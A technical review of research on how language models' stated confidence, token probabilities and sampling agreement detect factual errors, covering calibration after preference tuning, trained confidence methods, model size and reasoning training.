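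This account doesn't fully explain the overconfidence that Leng and colleagues measured. In their training runs, ordinary PPO worsened both the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence, even though its training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores. A preference for high numbers is therefore unlikely to have had a direct effect in those runs. The model may have learned a generally assured style and carried it over to numbers, but the experiment doesn't test that.

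They propose two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence, so that it learns to prefer a high number on the better answer and a low number on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer with its confidence line removed, Δ is a running average of such rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If an answer scores 1 above average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 0.2 subtracts 0.6. If it scores 1 below average, stating 0.9 subtracts 0.8.

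Leng and colleagues tested both remedies on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with six datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and professional knowledge. Both remedies gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Adding confidence questions to PPO without correcting the reward model worked less well, so practice at stating confidence can't explain the whole gain.

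Neither remedy directly rewards calibrated probabilities. PPO-C's correction is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model earns the most expected reward by stating 10 out of 10 for any answer that will probably score above average, even if the probability is only 60%. Both methods also define a good answer as one that the reward model or the preference data favour, and such an answer can be false.

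### Thirty base and instruct models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) updated the comparison in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, testing 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the researchers asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and recorded the probability it gave to the option it chose. On two sets of short-answer questions, they compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversing its sign so that higher values mean more confidence.

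| Measure | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| ECE of option probabilities | 0.129 to 0.140 | 0.286 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with option probabilities | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The last row averages ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, and the instruct version had the higher correlation in nine of them. The increase in the third row falls just short of statistical significance.

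These results fit the idea of two opposite effects, since the confidence that instruct models state agrees more with the variation in their answers but is further from how often they are correct. Asking for confidence was also no better calibrated than reading the option probabilities in instruct models, and it was worse calibrated in base models.

Differences in the prompts could explain part of both patterns. In the classification tasks, the base models saw two solved examples with middling scores, such as 5 and 6, which may have kept their stated confidence, and therefore their ECE, low. In the TriviaQA prompts, the solved examples had random scores. A base model will tend to continue that pattern and give random scores too, whereas an instruct model can follow the written description of the scale.

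Two signals can also agree without either one detecting errors. If a model repeats a misconception in every sample and rates it 10, its stated confidence and its semantic entropy agree completely. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In a small separate test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each classification question 16 times. Weighting each vote by its stated score increased accuracy from 73.1% with majority voting to 78.3%, so the scores must have carried some information about correctness.

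Stated scores often cluster between 8 and 10, which makes it hard to tell items apart. Irrelevant text also changes them. Across three models, the average score rose from 8.43 to 8.81 after a compliment and to 8.61 after criticism of the previous answer. In both cases, the correlation between the scores and the option probabilities fell by almost half or more. Telling the models to report the probabilities computed in their final layer made no significant difference.

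### More trust in an answer from its own side of the chat

How a claim is presented also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took MMLU questions and placed each of the four options, in turn, in either the user's message or the assistant's reply, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct.

Moving the same option into the assistant's reply raised confidence in all six tuned models, on average by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

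Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a model that defers to users should trust their answers more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had reason to give. But the researchers assigned these answers, so the effect doesn't require the model to have generated them. The percentage prompts also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that wording from the effect of the answer's position in the chat.

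Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect options. This increase harms calibration, but its effect on ranking is unclear without AUROC values. To avoid the problem, a program that checks a biography can put each extracted claim in a fresh user message, as many already do, instead of asking the model to rate what it has just written.

The same experiments offer a direct comparison between asking and reading. The table gives average ECE over the six pairs of models.

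| Score | Base | Tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The letter probabilities beat stated percentages in every tuned model. This is not directly comparable with the 2023 result, which seemed to favor stated percentages, because Tian and colleagues scored only the model's preferred answer, while this test scored all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that gave every option 85% would have an ECE of 0.60 here. Letter probabilities have to add up to 1, but the model rated each option separately, and its four ratings added up to much more than 100% on average.

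Judging an atomic claim is like making these separate ratings, because the model does not divide probability among competing claims. But usually well over a quarter of the claims in a biography are true, so the same tendency to agree would produce a smaller ECE.

### Training the number itself

The methods so far take stated confidence as ordinary tuning leaves it, or adjust it through a general reward for good answers. A developer can instead reward a model directly for stating a number that matches the facts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. Their main reward is

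$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\log c_i+(1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where n is the number of sentences, c_i is the stated confidence and f_i is the factuality of sentence i, both between 0 and 1. A language model judges f_i by comparing the sentence with retrieved evidence. λ and R_max only set the scale.

For a given f, the fraction is largest when c equals f. If seven in ten similar sentences are true, stating 0.7 gives an average logarithmic score of −0.61, and stating 0.95 gives −0.93. The formula therefore rewards a calibrated number, unlike PPO-C's linear correction, which would favour the highest number.

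The researchers first used SFT to teach the format, then trained with either GRPO on the reward or DPO on pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had identical sentences but different scores, and the preferred answer was the one whose scores matched the evidence. The table shows the results for Llama on biographies of the 183 people from FActScore. All the methods rated the same fixed texts. ECE here is a variant for sentences that may be partly true.

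| Score | ECE | Spearman correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without special training | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| P(True) | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with 10 samples | 0.265 | 0.59 |
| LUQ, a sampling method for long answers | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence after SFT | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence after DPO | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence after GRPO | 0.042 | 0.65 |

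The Spearman correlation measures how far two orderings agree, so it serves the same purpose here as AUROC. SFT on correctly scored sentences produced most of the ranking gain, and DPO or GRPO produced nearly all of the calibration gain. The trained scores were far better calibrated than LUQ's but only slightly better at ranking, and in a test with Gemma they took a twentieth of the processing time. DPO's success here shows that preference tuning needn't produce overconfidence. Its effect depends largely on whether the preferred answers have more accurate scores or just more confident ones.

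A score for a whole sentence can't show which of its claims is false, as in the sentence about Ylona Garcia's television shows. Much of the correlation may also come from differences in scores between well-known and obscure people. When the researchers hid the scores of earlier sentences in a test on another dataset, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for the GRPO-trained model and from 0.60 to 0.52 for the DPO-trained model. They see the earlier scores as useful anchors. Those scores may help by indicating how well the model knows the subject, but the unfamiliar prompt format could also have caused some of the drop.

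### Separate stages for confidence and factuality

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) scores confidence for each atomic claim instead of each sentence. Its method, CURE, trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about a question, list the claims it plans to make with a confidence for each, and then write the answer from that list. A program can then drop claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

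Liu and Wang used GRPO with a reward based on the Brier score to encourage both true claims and accurate confidence. As training made more of the claims true, high confidence was rewarded more often, until about 95% of the stated confidence scores exceeded 0.9. GRPO also compares whole answers with different claims, so differences in how many claims were true obscured differences in how well the confidence scores matched the claims' truth.

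CURE trains factual accuracy and confidence in separate stages. SFT and a first round of GRPO teach the model to write relevant, checkable claims in the right format. DPO then trains confidence on pairs of outputs with the same claims, one with the original confidence scores and one with scores corrected after a fact check. The last stage uses GRPO again, which adds 0.4 to the reward for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one. This stage excludes the tokens that express confidence from the update.

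| Score, on atomic claims | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, original model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Stated confidence after SFT | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Stated confidence after the DPO stage | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Stated confidence after the last stage | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

On FactBench, which contains requests like those users make in practice, the best version with a joint reward reached an AUROC of 0.621, so the separate stages helped. On biographies, the original model's token probabilities still ranked claims slightly better than CURE's stated confidence and had a lower ECE (0.124 against 0.189). However, the two models wrote different claims. CURE raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. With Qwen3-4B, token probabilities were close to chance on all three benchmarks,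 while CURE's AUROC ranged from 0.625 to 0.672.

Liu and Wang attribute part of joint training's failure to GRPO's weak signal, and training with GRPO on confidence alone left AUROC at 0.602. Yet LoVeC achieved its lowest ECE on biographies with GRPO. LoVeC's reward gave only a small bonus for factuality, penalized confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, and applied to sentences with graded labels. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results, but nobody has tested the two rewards on the same model and claims.

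### New topics

LoVeC provides the clearer test of transfer. Its training data came only from WildHallu, a collection of people, places, products and other entities that users had mentioned in conversations with chatbots. After GRPO, the model's ECE was 0.025 on held-out WildHallu entities, 0.042 on the biographies and 0.062 on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The Spearman correlation was higher on both new datasets than on WildHallu. The learned scores therefore transferred to new sets of entities, but in all three tests the model described an entity and a fact-checking model judged the description against web or Wikipedia pages. Zhang and colleagues also report competitive results on short TriviaQA answers, but they didn't test professional fields such as medicine or law.

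CURE also ranked claims about equally well on all three benchmarks, with an AUROC between 0.667 and 0.676. Its calibration varied more, with an ECE of 0.136 on FactBench, where 84.4% of claims were true, and 0.189 on biographies, where 65.9% were. A model that has learned to state high numbers because most of its claims are true will be overconfident on subjects it knows less well, even if it still gives doubtful claims lower numbers.

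### When asking beats reading

When a base model chooses among a few answer options, the probabilities it assigns to them are a better confidence signal than its stated confidence. Both comparisons with open models found the probabilities better calibrated.

For a chat model without special confidence training, the case for asking it to state its confidence is strongest when token probabilities are hidden, answers are short and the goal is calibration. Under those conditions, asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 for several guesses with a probability for each gave clearly better calibration than measuring how often sampled answers agreed, but all four models are old. In the two studies where option probabilities were available, asking was no better calibrated than using those probabilities in one and much worse in the other. On long computed answers, Amit and colleagues found that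 token scores beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking.

An ordinary chat model's stated confidence is a poor way to find errors in a biography. In the LoVeC test, its correlation with factuality was 0.11, compared with about 0.6 for the sampling methods. P(True) was only slightly better than stated confidence.

Training a model to state its confidence can change which signal works best. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way produced better-calibrated scores for sentences than sampling did, and ranked the sentences at least as well. For atomic claims, Liu and Wang found that trained confidence ranked claims better than token probabilities on two of three benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and on all three with Qwen3-4B. They didn't compare it with a sampling signal, which is stronger than token probabilities on biographies.

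## What a larger model changes

A larger model usually makes fewer factual errors, but not every signal for detecting those errors improves with size. Among tuned models, the larger versions rate their own claims more reliably, while agreement between their sampled answers becomes a slightly weaker sign that a claim is true.

### Seven models and two signals

The most direct evidence comes from *Atomic Calibration*, which tested seven instruction-tuned models on three sets of prompts. One set asks for biographies of 500 people, some famous and some obscure. The other two are LongFact, with 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu, with 7,917 entities. GPT-4o checked the models' claims against Wikipedia and Google search results.

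The researchers compared two signals at every model size. Sampling support is the share of 20 further answers that support a claim. Llama 3 8B judged the answers from every model, so the larger models didn't benefit from a better judge. Self-rating is the model's stated confidence in a claim, from 0 to 10. Each arrow in the table runs from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Prompts | Models | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, self-rating | ECE, sampling | ECE, self-rating |
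|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 0.831 → 0.825 | 0.711 → 0.732 | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.268 → 0.106 |
| Biographies | Mistral, 7B → 8x7B | 0.819 → 0.798 | 0.650 → 0.708 | 0.137 → 0.123 | 0.445 → 0.153 |
| Biographies | Qwen2, 7B → 72B | 0.838 → 0.834 | 0.642 → 0.716 | 0.109 → 0.112 | 0.415 → 0.114 |
| LongFact | Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 0.773 → 0.737 | 0.669 → 0.742 | 0.085 → 0.083 | 0.035 → 0.042 |
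| LongFact | Mistral, 7B → 8x7B | 0.801 → 0.763 | 0.679 → 0.726 | 0.084 → 0.078 | 0.100 → 0.053 |
| LongFact | Qwen2, 7B → 72B | 0.819 → 0.766 | 0.626 → 0.771 | 0.063 → 0.076 | 0.035 → 0.061 |
| WildHallu | Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 0.820 → 0.783 | 0.798 → 0.812 | 0.111 → 0.095 | 0.053 → 0.043 |
| WildHallu | Mistral, 7B → 8x7B | 0.813 → 0.778 | 0.681 → 0.729 | 0.127 → 0.098 | 0.197 → 0.076 |
| WildHallu | Qwen2, 7B → 72B | 0.825 → 0.777 | 0.704 → 0.792 | 0.095 → 0.086 | 0.082 → 0.040 |

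In all nine comparisons, the AUROC of sampling support fell and that of self-rating rose. Sampling support fell by at most 0.021 on biographies and by 0.035 to 0.053 on the other two sets, while self-rating rose by 0.014 to 0.145. The researchers give no margins of error, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. The nine comparisons also aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and prompts.

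The researchers conclude that the calibration of self-judgment improves with a larger model, while that of sampling changes little. This fits most of the ECE columns, but it leaves out that sampling ranks claims less well with a larger model.

### Where self-rating overtakes sampling

On WildHallu, sampling was the better signal for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (0.820 against 0.798), but self-rating was better for the 70-billion-parameter version (0.812 against 0.783). The order also reversed between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models. Both families showed the same reversal on LongFact, but self-rating led by a negligible 0.005 in the larger models.

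Mistral's order did not reverse on any of the three sets. Mistral 8x7B uses only part of its parameters for each token, so it may be less of a step up than its name suggests. The middle-sized Qwen2 also uses only about 14 billion of its 57 billion parameters per token, and sampling still scored higher for that model on WildHallu (0.817 against 0.772). The reversals appeared only in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, which use all their parameters for every token, but four models are too few to establish a threshold.

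On biographies, sampling stayed ahead at every size, so it is still worth using with a 70-billion-parameter model. Its lead shrank from 0.12–0.20 in the small models to 0.09–0.12 in the large ones. For the entities and topics in the other two sets, a large Llama or Qwen2 model's rating of its own claims ranks them about as well as sampling 20 further answers. Self-rating was also faster on the researchers' hardware, taking 30 minutes for 500 samples, compared with 1.3 hours for the sampling methods. Combining the two signals can work better than using either alone.

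Asking small models for a numerical rating may also understate how well they can judge their own claims. For the three smallest models, P(True) ranked biographical claims with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 for self-rating. On WildHallu, when the prompt included the topic, P(True) from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.835, slightly ahead of sampling. Self-judgment with P(True) may therefore overtake sampling at a smaller model size than the table suggests, though the study doesn't report P(True) for the larger models.

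### Better calibration without better ranking

If every claim gets the same confidence, AUROC is 0.5 at any accuracy, as with the collapsed scores described earlier, but ECE depends on the share of claims that are true. At a constant 95% confidence, ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 if a larger model raises that share from 60% to 90%.

Llama 3's self-ratings on biographies show a milder version of this pattern. In the larger model, ECE fell 60%, from 0.268 to 0.106, while AUROC rose only from 0.711 to 0.732. Given 100 random pairs, each with one true and one false claim, the larger model would rank about two more pairs correctly than the smaller one.

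The 70-billion-parameter Llama's lower ECE may come from rating its claims more cautiously or from writing more true ones. The study doesn't give the share of true claims for the larger models, so we can't tell which. About 47.5% of the smaller model's biographical claims were true, so if its ECE of 0.268 was entirely overconfidence, its average rating was about 0.74. A larger model with the same average rating would reach an ECE of 0.106 if about 64% of its claims were true.

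For Qwen2, the same calculation would require the share of true claims to rise from 50% to 80%. A rise that large seems unlikely because it would normally also lower the Brier score of sampling support, which barely changed (0.167 for the smallest model and 0.166 for the largest). So the larger Qwen2 probably did give lower ratings.

ECE can also get worse while a signal becomes more useful. On LongFact, the ECE of Qwen2's self-ratings rose from 0.035 to 0.061 with the larger model, but their AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.771. Someone who measured only ECE would conclude that the self-ratings had become worse, but a program that deletes doubtful claims would work much better with the larger model.

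### Why sampling may work less well on larger models

Nobody has established why sampling support ranks claims less well in larger models. The explanations below are hypotheses, and several could be true at once.

The larger models may make fewer errors but repeat the remaining ones more consistently. Suppose a small model's false claims are 70% guesses and 30% firmly learned misconceptions. A true claim has more support than a guess 95% of the time, but more support than a misconception only half the time. AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. If a larger model corrects half of the guesses and none of the misconceptions, it makes 35% fewer errors, but AUROC falls to 0.74. It falls because the corrected errors were the easy ones to detect, even though the remaining errors are no harder to detect than before.

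The Brier scores are consistent with the larger models making fewer errors. For Llama 3 on LongFact, the Brier score of sampling support improved from 0.114 to 0.093, even though AUROC fell and ECE barely changed. The most likely reason is that a larger share of the claims were true. When few claims are false, even a constant confidence score can get a low Brier score. For example, assigning 0.9 to every claim gives a Brier score of 0.09 if 90% of the claims are true.

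Other results suggest that a larger model's remaining errors may be more consistent, but they come from models that differ in more than size. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, support ranked biographical claims less well for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini, and less well for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their developers don't publish the sizes of these models. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o had the highest agreement between its direct answers and its biographies (0.927 on a scale from 0 to 1) but the lowest AUROC for support (0.732). Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had an agreement of only 0.679 but an AUROC of 0.880. Consistent answers can reflect real knowledge as well as repeated mistakes, so this pattern doesn't show that GPT-4o's errors were more consistent.

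Labeling errors could explain part of the drop in AUROC. Suppose the fact checker wrongly marks 3% of true claims as false. If half of all claims are true, these mistakes make up about 3% of the claims labeled false. If 90% are true, the mistakes make up 21%. Since these claims are actually true, we shouldn't expect sampling support to give them low scores. A signal with an AUROC of 0.85 under perfect labels would therefore have a measured AUROC of 0.84 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. The same errors would also lower the measured AUROC of self-rating, so if this explanation is right, self-rating improved by more than the table shows.

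If some of the AUROC for sampling comes from separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, that part should shrink for a model that has learned more of the subjects well. AUROC may have fallen least on biographies because the set includes people about whom even a 70-billion-parameter model has learned little.

Omissions may also matter. A larger model can state more facts about a subject but can't fit them all into one answer, so each fact may appear in fewer of the 20 samples. *Atomic Calibration* found that support was lowest in the middle of answers, and suggests that this is where answers give specific details, which differ from sample to sample. The variant of sampling that ignores omissions would help test this explanation, but the study reports it only for the small models, where it ranked biographical claims much worse, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66.

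Comparing how often samples support true and false claims at each model size would help distinguish two of these explanations. Support for false claims should rise with size if larger models repeat their errors more consistently, while support for true claims should fall if omissions are responsible. Careful labels would matter, because true claims the checker marked false would also look like consistent errors.

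### P(True) and model size in 2022

Before any of these models existed, Kadavath and colleagues found that self-judgment improves with size. They tested P(True) on base models with up to 52 billion parameters, which judged their own whole answers rather than atomic claims. The tasks included trivia questions, passage completion, arithmetic and word problems, and short Python programs.

Larger models were better at judging their own answers on almost every task. Models were substantially more accurate on the answers to which they gave a P(True) above 0.5 than they were overall, and this gap widened as models grew. The researchers concluded that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

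Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers also helped, though more on short answers than on long ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the model judging them. A larger model checking its own answers therefore has a harder task than a smaller model checking its own, so its scores on this task may understate how much better it is at judging. The finding also gives some support to the idea that the errors larger models still make are harder to detect, although it concerns self-judgment, not sampling.

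On the Python tasks, Brier scores did not improve with size. The smallest models' programs almost never worked, so those models could score well by rejecting nearly everything they wrote.

### Size and calibration in base models

Two studies of base models seem to disagree about whether size improves calibration. Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The effect of size is therefore easier to isolate than in most commercial families.

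On ordinary next-token prediction, every Pythia model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made only a slight difference. When the models produced the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, both accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, ECE fell steadily as the models grew, even though accuracy stayed close to chance at all sizes.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of what they couldn't do. Their confidence did move into a lower, narrower range, which would be appropriate for a model that is mostly guessing. But lowering confidence on every answer, right or wrong, would also reduce ECE, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the larger models could tell which of their answers were right.

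Calibration also improved with size in Llama 2, OPT and the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 family. The trend was less regular in the original LLaMA models, so size is probably not the only influence.

Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they sampled answers and grouped them by meaning. Developers often don't disclose how much data and computing power went into a model, so the researchers used accuracy as a proxy for scale. Among base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated.

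Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to the kind of calibration each study measured. A small model's letter probabilities on a multiple-choice test can be badly calibrated because the model doesn't handle the format well. In free answers, even a small model can be calibrated if its samples vary widely on questions it can't answer. The earlier argument about cross-entropy loss also predicts calibration without explicitly depending on model size.

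Zhu and colleagues' own results give some support to this view. They tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. Its ECE on next-token prediction dropped early and stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it finishes learning.

Tuned models are often overconfident, and higher accuracy lowers the maximum calibration error that an overconfident model can have. Among the overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, accuracy had little relation to calibration error beyond this limit.

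### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly agree that self-judgment benefits from size, but they rarely measure it on atomic claims.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger Qwen3 models had better calibration and ranking across three kinds of confidence score, but the gains leveled off, and the 8-billion-parameter version was often competitive. The study also found that small models could get a misleadingly good AUROC on one score, in which a judge model rates how uncertain an answer sounds. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge rated those answers as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones without measuring what the model knew.

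A larger model isn't necessarily better at judging its own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was better at checking its own answers than one with 1.5 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was less reliable than its size would suggest. The study covers only a few sizes in each family, so it can't establish a general trend.

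Evidence on sampling is more mixed:

- *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compared reasoning models from Qwen3-4B to the 120-billion-parameter GPT OSS. Stated confidence generally ranked answers better as size increased, while semantic entropy improved less steadily.
- *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested a detector that checks whether a model is consistent about the key facts in its answer. It worked about equally well on Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with moderate gains on two of three question sets. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which also depends on how common errors are.
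- *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. It likewise concludes that self-evaluation improves with scale and sampling does not. But the choice of signal mattered far more for AUROC, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 between methods, than the size of the model did.

In the multimodal study, thresholds set on one task for flagging doubtful answers worked better on other tasks when the model was stronger. AUROC doesn't measure this advantage, so a larger model may be easier to use even when its AUROC has hardly improved.

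It is unclear whether token probabilities detect false claims better in larger models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that sequence probability and perplexity, a measure based on the average token log-probability, became better indicators of hallucination in larger models, while several other metrics showed no consistent pattern. But on the names and dates in HalluEntity, the choice of model made little difference to detection.

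We found no claim-level comparison between small and large versions of the newest model families. Fan and colleagues tested claims from several recent models, but not from a small and a large version in the same family. Bouchard and colleagues came closest by testing sampling on pairs of commercial models, but they did not run a matching test of self-rating.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could fill this gap. The model writes atomic claims and states a confidence for each one. It then gives P(True) for each claim in response to a second prompt, and a program counts how many of three further answers contain the same claim. Running this method on two sizes of model from one family would compare all three signals on the same claims. But three samples allow only four support scores, so many claims would tie, and a fair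 test of sampling would need more samples.

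## What training for step-by-step reasoning changes

A reasoning model writes a long text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace usually reaches a conclusion, which the model then copies into the answer. The answer's tokens can therefore have probabilities near 1 even if much of the trace goes back and forth between different answers.

The probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over all the traces r that the model might write:

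$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A token-probability signal uses only the last factor, for the one trace the model wrote. Suppose six in ten traces lead to answer A and four to answer B, and after each trace the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer that trace led to and 0.01 to the other. The token score is then almost always 0.99, yet the model's overall probability of answering A is only about 0.60. Sampling can recover that 0.60 only if every sample includes a new trace. The model writes its stated confidence after the trace, so that number can reflect any doubts recorded there.

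### Accuracy rises and ranking falls

SALT, the benchmark of long computed answers, gives the most direct evidence on token probabilities. Amit and colleagues compared instruct and reasoning models of the same architecture and size, scoring only the tokens of the final answer. They report in the main text that the reasoning models had 78.2% higher precision (the share of generated units that are correct), 60.8% lower ECE and 23.3% lower AUROC.

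These are relative changes, so a 23.3% drop would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.58, close to chance. The appendix gives medians for the same comparison, but only the median for precision, about 78%, matches the main text. The median improvement in ECE was about 16%, and the median loss of AUROC was about 5%, which would lower 0.75 to 0.71. For a typical pair, the changes in calibration and ranking are therefore probably smaller than the main text's figures.

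Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) had weaker effects. Instruct models gained a little precision and lost about 2% of their AUROC at the median. When reasoning models were given the same prompt, their median gain in precision stayed at about 78%, but their loss of AUROC rose to 11.6%.

One possible reason ranking suffers is that reasoning corrects the easy errors and leaves the hard ones, as may happen in larger models. But the extra prompt lowered AUROC further without raising median precision, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Amit and colleagues also found no relationship between precision and ranking across their models, and they treat the loss of ranking as a separate side effect of reasoning.

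Copying could produce such an effect. If a model computes a matrix entry as 135 instead of 153, it may copy the wrong number into its answer with as much certainty as it copies the correct numbers around it. Scoring each number where it first appears in the trace would test this, but SALT excludes those tokens.

### Where the better calibration comes from

Reasoning training could lower ECE by making more answers correct, which reduces an overconfident model's calibration error, or by improving the confidence scores themselves. Amit and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with a mediation analysis. They first estimated how much reasoning training raises precision, then how ECE depends on precision and reasoning training together.

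The effect through precision reduced ECE by about 0.10. The direct effect increased it by 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.049. The researchers conclude that higher accuracy explains the whole calibration gain.

That conclusion is plausible, but the analysis can't rule out a modest direct effect in either direction. A related check used 35 non-reasoning models to fit the relationship between precision and ECE, then used that relationship to predict ECE for nine reasoning models. Their actual ECE averaged 0.039 higher than predicted, a difference just short of statistical significance.

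The mediation analysis also assumes a straight-line relationship between precision and ECE, although the study found a V-shaped one. More precise models had lower ECE up to a precision of 60%, and higher ECE above that. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why adding the chain-of-thought prompt to reasoning models increased the median ECE improvement from 16% to 21% with no further gain in precision.

All these ECE values describe rescaled scores, so they don't show whether a reasoning model's raw token probabilities are calibrated.

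### Final letters that stay uncertain

Some reasoning models still spread probability over several answers after their trace has settled on one. Müller and colleagues had reasoning models write their traces before choosing a letter on a multiple-choice question, then recorded the probability of that letter. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability fell on one letter, as in the polarized instruct models. In Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, it stayed spread over several letters, and calibration was about as good as in the base models or better.

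Müller and colleagues also found differences in the traces. Those from gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early, while those from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 explored several options and included expressions of doubt, which made them much longer. The researchers suggest that considering several options keeps probability spread across them, and that the providers' training pipelines are the most plausible reason for the difference. They present this as a hypothesis because the study did not vary any training stage separately.

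The grouping by provider is also based on six models: two from OpenAI, one from Mistral, two from DeepSeek and one from Qwen. The two "DeepSeek-R1" models are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, so they may be better evidence about imitating reasoning than about reinforcement learning. The most informative comparison within one provider is between Mistral's instruct models, which did not show polarization, and Magistral, which did. This suggests that reasoning training can cause a collapse that instruction tuning had not.

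A useful score needs spread-out probabilities, but these can still rank answers poorly. Müller and colleagues judged the models by calibration, so the difference they found between the models doesn't show whether Qwen3's letter probabilities identify its wrong answers better than gpt-oss's identify its own.

### The right answer without a majority

Sampling whole traces avoids the problem of a settled final token, but step-by-step reasoning can still worsen the calibration of sampling scores. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration requires a base model to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. On a hard math problem, it usually can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach answers it couldn't have given immediately, but this also breaks the mechanism behind calibration.

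In tests on math problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the most common of 50 sampled answers was nearly always correct, even though many of the samples often gave other answers.

For example, suppose 22 of 50 traces reach the correct answer, 42, and the other 28 contain errors that lead to many different numbers. The confidence score is 22/50, or 0.44. If the most common answer is right on nearly every question like this, accuracy is close to 100%, so the score is more than 50 percentage points too low. Making 42 more likely would reduce the pretraining loss, but the model would have to predict from the start which of its possible traces lead to 42.

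Instruct models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level problems. Raising every confidence score would therefore improve calibration on GSM8K but worsen it on OpenMathInstruct.

The underconfident scores might still rank questions well. If the leading answer has a share of 0.44 on questions the model gets right and 0.20 on those it gets wrong, the scores separate the two groups perfectly. This also helps explain why Müller and colleagues found agreement between final answers reliable over long reasoning, since their correlation measure doesn't drop just because all the scores are too low.

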